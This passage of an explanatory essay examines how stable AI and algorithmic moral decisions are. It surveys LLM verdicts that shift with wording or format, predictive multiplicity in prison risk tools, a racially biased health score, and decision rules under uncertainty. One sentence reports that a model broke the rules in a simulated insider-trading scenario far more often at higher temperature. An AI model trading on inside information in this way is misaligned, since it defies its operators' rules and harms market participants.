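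Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person and removing the forum's jargon. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

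| Verdicts that changed, in per cent | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive cues | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Change of viewpoint | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| No change: three runs of the original disagree | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last row as background noise and conclude that surface edits do little. This comparison slightly understates the effect of surface edits, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the single run used for each rewrite. If a model gives a different verdict one time in 20, three runs will disagree about 14 per cent of the time, but one new run will differ from the majority only about 6 per cent of the time. Surface edits therefore probably had a small real effect, most clearly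 on GPT-4.1. The effect of viewpoint is too large for noise to explain. Across all the rewrites, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts switched between assigning the narrator some blame and none.

The format of the request also affected the verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent. In the full sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts from these structured formats matched 67.6 per cent of the time.

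When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Some of this fall may be measurement error, since another model sorted the free-form answers into categories. Two people who sorted a sample with extra ambiguous cases agreed on only 66.1 per cent of the sample.

The researchers conclude that format matters more than anything else they changed, but their samples are hard to compare. They chose posts for the format test so that GPT-4.1's four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, 55.6 per cent of verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The format test therefore contained more close cases, so its higher rates of changed verdicts don't prove that format matters more than viewpoint.

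Longer deliberation did not solve the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason step by step before answering (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), and 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changed with the format. By autumn 2026, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were two numbered generations behind their developers' newest models.

### Newer models

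In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. A scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

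Irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, did not change the average advice, whereas relevant new facts moved it by up to 0.66 points. For example, after a model advised a guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, the user replied that there was no internet connection and only two hours left before departure. The models did well on this test, though verdicts that changed in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

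The models did worse when the researchers counted individual verdicts. Swapping the order of the two reasons changed whether a model recommended the action in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 per cent. The models tended to favour whichever reason came last, mainly when the reasons arrived in separate messages. If the user began by stating an opinion, GPT and both Gemini models moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, while Claude did not move significantly.

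No model met all the criteria. Claude was the least swayed by opinions, but also the least responsive to new facts. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, a new reason for acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points. Claude may give new reasons too little weight, or these reasons may have been weak. Tennant and colleagues did not measure how persuasive they were.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM 5.1, Mistral Large 2512 and Llama 3.3. In one scenario, the model could stop a chemical leak with an emergency code that no manager had approved. In another, it could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in a third, it could directly answer a question about a financial firm's data policy instead of sending a link. The researchers ran each ambiguous version 100 times.

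Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap between two paraphrases, a difference of 99 percentage points in its rate of acting at one level of stakes in one scenario. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. Yet Claude Sonnet responded well to a relevant change. It recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2 per cent when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

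Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 overall for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policy. Three scenarios are too few to rank models, but they show that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each announced a new numbered generation since the two studies ran their tests. Neither study covers a model released since mid-2026, so they can't show whether the newer models are steadier.

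### Randomness, wording and missing facts

A language model's moral verdict can vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, because someone phrased the case differently, or because a fact is missing and different guesses about it lead to different verdicts. These causes need different remedies.

Suppose a language model advises the doctor about the man with the infected leg, and doctors describe his case in two equally common ways. The model recommends accepting his refusal in 90 per cent of runs with one wording and 20 per cent with the other. Count "accept" as 1 and anything else as 0. The overall rate is 55 per cent, and the variance of the verdicts, 0.2475, splits into two parts:

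$$\text{runs: } \frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{2} = 0.125 \qquad \text{wording: } \left(\frac{0.9 - 0.2}{2}\right)^2 = 0.1225$$

A developer can reduce the first part by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. In a simulated insider-trading case, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6.

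But removing the randomness can increase the dependence on wording. If the model always gave its more common answer to each wording, it would accept the refusal every time with the first and never with the second. The variance between runs would fall to zero, and the variance due to wording would rise from 0.1225 to 0.25. The advice would look consistent to a doctor who always used the same phrase. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and still found that the order of the reasons mattered.

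In the terms used earlier, variation between runs is aleatoric, and the developer's ignorance of how the model will react to an untested phrase is epistemic. Testing can reduce that ignorance, but it does not fix the model's dependence on wording, which is a defect in how the model reaches its verdict.

Repeating or rephrasing the request cannot reduce the epistemic uncertainty about the man's lactate, because every version leaves out the same fact. A model could recommend accepting his refusal every time when it should have asked for a blood test.

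In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. Of these, 28 measured consistency, but only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Every test of invariance relies on someone's judgment that a change does not matter, and some of these judgments are doubtful. One of Oh and Demberg's supposedly trivial edits replaced "which case is better for autonomous driving" with "which case is better for you", but a passenger could reasonably answer the two questions differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", but someone who makes an honest mistake can be at fault without being an asshole. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if readers could legitimately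 understand two paraphrases differently.

Retelling a story in the third person can also remove information. A first-person account shows that the narrator is a party to the quarrel, so a careful reader allows for bias. In one of the published examples, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair". The new version omits the former partner's sex and no longer shows that the narrator has a stake in the quarrel. A doctor similarly removes evidence about whether a patient is competent when she writes "patient declines transfer" instead of recording his shifting explanations.

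Two reviewers judged that all 100 of the rewritten posts they checked kept the core conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a change of viewpoint can subtly alter how a reader sees someone's intentions, which can be morally relevant. The 24.3 per cent therefore probably includes both real failures and reasonable responses to a changed story. Researchers could separate the two by stating in the third-person version that the main person wrote the account. If the original verdict returned, the model had probably been using that information; otherwise, the style of the text would be a more likely explanation.

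A tiny edit can also change the meaning of a scenario. People consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models rated the two campaigns about the same. The models would pass a test that treated all small edits as irrelevant, even though they failed to respond to a morally important difference.

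Changing the label on an option is a much safer test, because nobody could defend sparing different people because of a letter. Changing a person's race or sex is more open to dispute. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas that involved such characteristics, and found significant biases in all nine. The open models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups, which someone might defend if they think past disadvantage strengthens a person's claim. Since calling a feature irrelevant is sometimes a moral position, developers should publish their list of irrelevant changes before a test, so that the people affected can object.

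### Are people any steadier?

Human moral judgments also shift with order and wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) concludes that whether these effects are larger in language models "remains unsettled". Studies that measured both humans and models have had mixed results.

Language models differ most clearly from people in how they respond to the phrasing of a question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and the models usually recommended inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I keep the promise?" and to "Should I break the promise?". The study found no such tendency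 in people. These models are now at least two years old, and GPT-4o's result suggests that not all models had this bias even then.

People were also steadier than models in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026). Adding an emotion such as pride or fear to a situation systematically shifted the ratings of seven models, especially the smaller ones, but did not shift human annotators' ratings in the same way. Fear can excuse some actions, so a shift is not always a mistake, but the annotators evidently did not think fear changed these cases much.

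Other changes affect the judgments of both people and models. In *A moral Turing test*, two GPT-3.5 models and 30 people more readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several when the act was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley instead of pushing someone in front of it. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference is morally relevant, so it is hard to say whether this agreement counts for or against the models. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), changes of context shifted both people's choices and the models'. But most of the models responded most strongly to explicit statements about consequences, whereas people responded more to implicit emotional cues, so a model's judgments can be about as changeable as a person's but change in different cases.

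Human inconsistency is a fair reason not to demand perfect invariance from a machine, but it is a weaker defence of using one model everywhere. Doctors swayed by wording are likely to be swayed in different ways, but a hospital that gives every doctor the same model and prompt format exposes all its patients to the same bias. A developer choosing between van Nuenen and Sachdeva's formats would have decided whether 38 or 9 per cent of narrators received sole blame.

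## Why a decision that could easily have gone the other way needs justifying

Decisions in the earlier examples flipped with a sensor reading, an expert's certainty factor or the wording of a request. Looking for such flips costs time and money, and an organisation whose system is accurate overall may wonder why it should bother. The moral argument for robustness analysis, which is the search for flips, has four premises:

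1. The decision affects someone's serious interests.
2. The evidence allows several values of an input or parameter.
3. The decision flips within that range.
4. Whoever makes such a decision owes the person a reason that does not rest on an arbitrary choice among those values.

If all four are true, the organisation has to look for flips before it uses the system, because otherwise it can't know whether it has such a reason. It can't leave the search to the people affected. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that prisoners usually cannot see the rule that produced their risk score, let alone the rules that might have replaced it.

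### Ten equally accurate models

The model itself can be uncertain. Developers usually train one model and use it, but a different sample of records or different random starting values might have given them another that was just as accurate. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) adds that recorded outcomes are partly chance, so the same people might have had different outcomes, which might also have led to a different but equally accurate model. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of models that perform about equally well but make different predictions about the same person.

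Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure it with self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random from the same training process agree about a person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models give one answer and $B_1$ give the other, then $B_0B_1$ of the $B(B-1)/2$ pairs disagree, and the estimate is

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Suppose a prison service trains ten equally accurate models to predict reoffending and tries them on 100 prisoners who want early release. All ten make the same prediction for 70 of the prisoners. Their predictions split nine to one for another 20, and six to four for the last 10.

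$$\text{nine to one: } 1 - \frac{2 \times 9 \times 1}{10 \times 9} = 0.80 \qquad \text{six to four: } 1 - \frac{2 \times 6 \times 4}{10 \times 9} = 0.47$$

The average over all 100 prisoners is high, at 0.91, but for ten of them the prediction depends largely on which model the service happened to train.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) use two measures for the whole group. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model, which is 30 per cent here. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the service switched to a single competing model. Discrepancy has a limit, because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If one model is wrong about 30 per cent of people and the other about 31 per cent, they can disagree about at most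 61 per cent.

Equally accurate models can therefore still disagree often. Suppose each of the ten models is wrong about 30 prisoners, and exactly three models are wrong about each prisoner. Then the models aren't unanimous about any prisoner, and the average self-consistency is only 0.53. Singh and Castillo proved that agreement is lowest when errors are spread as evenly as possible.

### How often real models disagree

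Much of the early evidence comes from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, whose records the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016. Marx and colleagues found that a linear model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on the choice of model. That figure includes people whose prediction only an unusual model would change, because the method looks for the most accurate linear model that reverses each person's prediction.

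Cooper and colleagues came closer to what a developer might have done by resampling the COMPAS training data 101 times and training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each sample. For about half the people, at least 19 of the 101 models predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly, so choosing one was much like tossing a coin.

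In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to diagnose medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Networks in the same group gave different diagnoses for 1.2 per cent of blood cell images with one type of network, and for 50 per cent of breast ultrasound images with another. Larger networks gave more stable diagnoses when they were also more accurate, but size alone made little difference.

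Singh and Castillo found a milder case in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 and that informs parole decisions. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy from a data set of about 17,500 releases. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people. These figures are almost the same as in the invented case. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold, although the models weighted the facts about a prisoner quite differently.

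However, Singh and Castillo kept only models with similarly small differences in error rates between groups, and they required that an adverse fact never lowered a model's predicted risk. They suggest that these requirements may have excluded some dissenting models. The search also could not cover every possible model, so the true number of people with a unanimous prediction may be lower. Together, the studies show that multiplicity can be severe or mild, so a developer has to measure it for each task.

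The results also depend on which models count as equally good. In one of Lockfisch and colleagues' ultrasound groups, accuracy varied by up to 16 per cent, yet their statistical test could not distinguish the models. Some of these models may well have been worse in ways a larger test would have exposed, which is a reason to run a larger test. Until then, having the best score is a weak justification for picking a model, because high scores on one set of images did not reliably predict high scores on another.

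The opposite mistake is to consider too wide a range of values. Almost any decision will flip if the range is wide enough, so anyone who reports a flip should also show that the value that caused it is consistent with the evidence.

### Does an arbitrary choice wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that people have a general right to non-arbitrary decisions. They consider a good applicant who is rejected by a lender's screening tool and complains that the decision was arbitrary. After examining several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that the complaint makes most sense as a claim that the tool serves the lender's own aims badly. But this complaint assumes that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profit more efficiently, and it is hard to see why anyone would have that duty. They therefore think a single arbitrary rejection is unfortunate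 but wrongs nobody.

They allow exceptions. An employer who has announced criteria may owe it to applicants to use them, and the stakes in criminal justice create a duty to be accurate. Rejecting someone because of race is also wrong, but not because it is arbitrary.

The exceptions matter because many ethically sensitive decisions resemble them. A welfare agency that demands repayment of a debt has a duty to get the amount right, whether or not accuracy serves its own aims. A hospital owes its patients careful judgement. If an equally good model would have reversed the decision, neither could justify it to the person affected by saying that this was the model it happened to train. The fourth premise is therefore sound where the decision-maker already owes the person an accurate or careful decision. It is doubtful for a private lender, and someone who accepts Creel and Hellman's argument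 should reject it in that case.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that if two models come from the same selection process and perform equally well, the evidence justifies their predictions equally. An applicant whom one model rejects and the other accepts can therefore contest the rejection, unless the decision-maker has good reason to think its own model is better. The paper concludes that multiplicity puts a lower limit on the probability that a decision is contestable in this way.

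Lotteries suggest that an arbitrary choice can be fair. If two patients have equal claims to one bed, drawing lots gives each the same chance, and many people would prefer that to an official's whim. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for randomizing some decisions of this kind but warns against it in criminal justice. The warning makes sense because a lottery is fair only between people with equal claims. Whether someone owes 5,525 dollars is a question of fact, and drawing lots would not make the demand fair.

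Training one model and using it for everyone is also a poor lottery. Training makes a single draw, usually without anybody noticing, and a patient who loses it loses every time, along with everyone who has the same recorded features. A hospital that wanted the fairness of a lottery would have to show that the patients had equal claims to a bed, tell them about the draw and hold a new draw for each bed.

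An organisation can also give a principled reason for how it settles disagreements between models. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces, following the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Among people released in 2019 who did not reoffend, this policy wrongly labelled 28 per cent as reoffenders, compared with 43 per cent for single models. But it missed 31 per cent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 per cent for single models. The policy is open to dispute because future victims also have serious interests, but it rests on a reason that both sides can debate, unlike a decision that depends on a random starting value.

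### One rule that excludes a person everywhere

Creel and Hellman think the moral problem begins when one rule decides the same person's case in many places. They call a system that makes uniform judgements across much of a sector an algorithmic leviathan. Suppose five employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a particular qualified applicant is

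$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. If the employers share one tool, it is 1 in 10. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the same people now suffer all of them.

Such sharing is common. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the same screening service, HireVue. Using different suppliers may not help much if they train their systems on the same data. In medicine, for example, the American patient data used to train deep-learning systems has come disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

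Exclusion from a whole field of work can leave someone without a decent range of opportunities, and Creel and Hellman argue that this needs justification whether or not the rule behind it is arbitrary. Unlike a rule that identifies good workers, an arbitrary rule has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

They recommend that employers keep several models of similar quality and choose one at random for each decision. If one of two equally good models rejects a qualified applicant and the other accepts her, five employers who choose independently will all reject her only about 3 per cent of the time ($0.5^5$). The total number of mistakes stays about the same, but they are less likely to all fall on the same person.

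This remedy deliberately makes decisions less stable, but it still depends on robustness analysis, because an employer has to find the equally good models before choosing among them. It also shows that stability can make things worse for someone a rule rejects, since a perfectly stable tool would reject the same qualified applicant every time she applied.

A government agency is often the only body that makes a given kind of decision. A job applicant can look for an employer that uses a different tool, but the people who received Robodebt notices had no other welfare agency to turn to. The argument about scale therefore gives agencies a reason, beyond their duty to be accurate, to look for decisions that could easily have flipped.

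### Best estimates and inconsistent people

A defender of automated decisions may reply that somebody has to act, and that acting on the best estimate gives the largest expected benefit. The hospital in an earlier example was right to send a nurse to a woman even though there was a 42 per cent chance that her true risk was below the threshold. On this view, "we acted on our best estimate" is a sufficient reason to give her.

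That reply is good when the evidence supports one estimate, but when ten models are equally good, the evidence supports ten estimates. The prison service could average them, and the average may well be more accurate than any single model, but it still depends on which ten models the service trained. Even so, the service might have done everything it reasonably could, and a prisoner who narrowly lost would then have no further complaint about arbitrariness.

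Expected benefit is also a reason to look for flips. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm and a careful review, which always finds the right answer, takes effort equivalent to 10. If decisions that all the models agree on are wrong 3 per cent of the time, reviewing one prevents 3 units of harm on average, which is less than the effort it takes. If decisions with a six-to-four split are wrong 40 per cent of the time, reviewing one prevents 40 units on average. The service can't direct its reviews to the second group unless it knows which decisions are in it.

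People are inconsistent too, and a parole board might be less consistent than the ten models. If so, replacing the board could be an improvement even if the models still disagreed on some cases. But the developer should still check for those disagreements. A developer can easily run ten models on one case, whereas nobody can make a board decide the same case ten times without remembering its earlier answers, so it is reasonable to expect more checking of the models than of the board.

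Many systems only advise a person, who may ignore an arbitrary score or follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have little evidence about whether differences between models affect people's decisions. Its field experiment on college admissions randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. A hospital could test its doctors the same way before relying on them to catch arbitrary scores.

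### A biased system can be perfectly robust

The most serious objection to robustness analysis is that a system may wrong people in decisions that never flip. An analysis that finds no flips could then make an unjust system look trustworthy.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score that American health organisations used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and their doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th. The researchers compared the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients with their later health.

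The score used medical costs as a proxy for medical need. It predicted costs well but underestimated how ill Black patients were. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among those at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The underestimate arose because health care spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the lower spending, including barriers to getting care and reduced trust in doctors.

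A search for flips could miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above 9,000 dollars. A white patient with a predicted cost of 10,000 dollars gets in. A Black patient who is just as ill has a predicted cost of 8,199 dollars, so she is refused. She would still be refused if her predicted cost were 800 dollars higher. If the hospital retrained the model ten times on similar records, all ten versions would probably learn the same gap in spending and refuse her.

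A defender of robustness analysis can reply that the hospital should also have varied what to predict, because that choice was itself uncertain. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by training three new models on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
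|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 14.1 per cent |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

All three outcomes were defensible, and each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A robustness analysis that included the choice of outcome would have shown this change.

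The reply is correct, but it is weaker than it seems. Somebody has to think of varying the outcome that the score predicts, and predicting cost was standard practice in the industry. Finding that a different outcome would change the decision also doesn't show which outcome is right. To show that, the researchers needed evidence of illness from outside the score, such as diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Robodebt's income averaging likewise needed checking against payslips.

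The doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each level of the score. By the paper's statistical test, this difference could easily be due to chance.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried training the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were working together on a better measure of health for a future version.

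### Is a robust decision more likely to be right?

Robustness might be evidence that a decision is correct, even if it doesn't prove it. *Robustness Quantification* (De Bock, 2025) describes a way to measure the robustness of an individual prediction and compares the result with accuracy.

In one version of the method, a classifier assigns a probability $P(x, y)$ to every combination of features $x$ and answer $y$. De Bock keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of that distribution and lets the remaining share $\varepsilon$ be anything at all, which gives a credal set. The robustness of a prediction is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which some distribution in the set first overturns it. The worst case puts the whole of $\varepsilon$ on the same features with the second most likely answer. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted answer and $\hat{y}_2$ the runner-up, the two tie when

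$$(1-\varepsilon)P(x,\hat{y}) = (1-\varepsilon)P(x,\hat{y}_2) + \varepsilon$$

Writing $\Delta$ for $P(x,\hat{y}) - P(x,\hat{y}_2)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Suppose a model is deciding whether a patient is ill or well. It assigns a probability of 0.06 to a patient being ill with a common set of symptoms, and 0.02 to a patient being well with the same symptoms. For a rare set, the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.002. The model is 75 per cent confident of illness in both cases, but the robustness is 0.038 for the common symptoms and only 0.004 for the rare ones. A much smaller error in the model could therefore reverse the answer for the patient with rare symptoms, a difference that ordinary confidence doesn't show.

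In 2014 De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci reported a strong correlation between an earlier robustness measure and accuracy, in recognising facial movements in posed images and on several public data sets. Detavernier and De Bock later tested the idea on naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat features as independent once the answer is known. Their measures continued to work well when training data was scarce or test cases were unlike the training data, while standard measures of uncertainty got worse. In a further comparison on benchmark data, neither approach was clearly better, but combining the two did better than either alone.

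*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that an uncertainty measure estimates how much uncertainty there is, whereas a robustness measure finds how much the model could tolerate before its prediction changed. The robustness measure therefore has an advantage when uncertainty is hard to estimate. But it still starts from the model's own probabilities, and *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) warns that its version of the measure may favour overconfident predictions. It recommends calibrating the model first, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often each answer turns out to be right.

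The correlation is good evidence that fragile predictions deserve more suspicion than robust ones. It is much weaker evidence that robust decisions are morally right, because these tests count a prediction as accurate when it matches the recorded answer. Applying De Bock's measure to the health score might well have shown that the most robust predictions were the most accurate about cost, but the score would have been just as biased about need.

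Robust predictions can also differ from the recorded answer. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all the networks in a group consistently misdiagnosed. Agreement among the RisCanvi models was high largely because they made mistakes about the same people. The single scoring models in that study were wrong about roughly 35 per cent of the people released in 2019.

Suppose a hospital finds that, of 100 decisions about patients, 80 are robust and 20 are fragile, and that 4 of the robust decisions and 8 of the fragile ones are wrong. Robust decisions are then right 95 per cent of the time and fragile ones 60 per cent. If doctors review the 20 fragile decisions and correct all the mistakes, they remove two thirds of the hospital's errors. The analysis can't distinguish the 4 wrong robust decisions from the 76 correct ones, so the hospital will find them only by checking what happened to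 the patients.

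## What a system should do when the evidence does not settle the decision

A hospital still has to make the decisions that it knows the evidence does not settle. It can act on its best estimate, guard against the worst case or refer the patient to a doctor, and these policies may lead to opposite treatments for the same patient. The choice of policy depends heavily on how bad each mistake would be, which also determines where to set the decision threshold.

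### Where a threshold comes from

The hospital in an earlier example sends a nurse to a patient at home if her risk of serious harm is above 0.25. Suppose it counts a visit as a cost of 1 and the harm as a loss of 4, and a visit always prevents the harm. If the risk is $p$, staying away has an expected loss of $4p$, so the hospital should send the nurse when

$$4p > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{\text{cost of intervening}}{\text{harm averted}} = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25$$

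If a visit prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be 0.5. If the hospital counted the harm as 10, it would be 0.1. A hospital that buys software with a threshold of 0.25 has therefore accepted somebody's view that the harm is four times as bad as a visit. (The stakes also affect how much evidence a system needs before anyone uses it, which the next section covers.)

People who believe in strict duties may reject this derivation. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains why duties are hard to apply under uncertainty. Banning every action that has any chance of breaking a rule would be far too restrictive. A common alternative is to forbid an action only if the chance of a violation exceeds some limit. But if the limit depends on the action's benefits, the duty starts to become an elaborate form of utilitarianism,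 which judges actions by the total good they produce. The formula above weighs risk against benefit in this way, so it suits a decision about a nurse's visit better than, say, a decision to treat someone against her will.

### Four rules for one patient

The interval calculation for the woman at home put her risk between 0.142 and 0.50. Her expected loss without a nurse is therefore between 0.57 and 2, while the loss from a visit is 1.

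The simplest rule is to maximise expected value at a single estimate. At the original estimate of 0.27, not sending the nurse has an expected loss of 1.08, so the hospital sends the nurse. It would not send the nurse at an estimate of 0.20, which is also consistent with the evidence.

Another rule is to choose the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of probability distributions under consideration. The worst expected loss is 1 with a visit and 2 without one, so the hospital sends the nurse. When only the risk is uncertain, this rule amounts to acting as if the risk were at the top of its range.

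A hospital could instead minimise its maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out, in expectation, than the best action would have been for the true risk. Sending the nurse is most regrettable if the risk is 0.14, and staying away is most regrettable if it is 0.50:

$$\text{send: } 1 - 0.57 = 0.43 \qquad \text{stay away: } 2 - 1 = 1$$

The hospital again sends the nurse. With two actions, this rule amounts to acting on the middle of the range, here 0.32, so it is less cautious than Γ-maximin. If a visit cost 1.5, a hospital using Γ-maximin would still send the nurse, but one minimising regret would not.

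Maximality is more permissive. It rules out an action only if some other action is better for every distribution in the credal set. A related rule, E-admissibility, allows an action if it is best for at least one distribution in the set. Staying away is better if the risk is below 0.25, and sending the nurse is better if it is above 0.25, so both rules allow either action. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options (Troffaes, 2018, *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*).

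With more options, maximality and E-admissibility can differ. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and a person chooses among six bets. One pays 2.35 whatever happens, and Γ-maximin selects it. Maximality also allows it, because no other single bet is better across the whole range. But E-admissibility excludes it, because for every probability in the range some other bet is better. A random choice between two of the other bets also has a higher expected payoff, whichever way the coin lands. The first pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first with a probability of 20 per cent and the second with 80 per cent gives an expected payoff of 2.4 on either side of the coin.

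Troffaes counts this against the sure bet. The argument is weaker for ethically sensitive decisions, where people may object to choosing a patient's treatment at random. A designer who forbids random choice has less reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues write in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility agree with expected utility when the credal set contains just one distribution. Maximality and E-admissibility allow more actions when the evidence is weaker, whereas Γ-maximin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. A doctor who saw only that action would not learn that the evidence was poor.

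### Does an open verdict paralyse the system?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* attributes to Williamson the objection that credal sets leave a decision-maker stuck when the rule permits both actions. It replies that representing such conflicts is one purpose of credal sets. That is a good reply for a theory of belief, but a hospital must still decide whether the patient gets a nurse tonight, so it needs a further policy, such as asking a doctor.

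Sequences of decisions create a more serious problem. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets on the same toss, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But the expected value of each bet on its own could be anything from −10 to 15, so maximality allows the person to refuse both. Γ-maximin requires the person to refuse both if it is applied to each bet separately, because the worst case is −10 for accepting and 0 for refusing. Someone minimising maximum regret would accept both, since accepting a bet risks a regret of 10 and refusing it risks 15.

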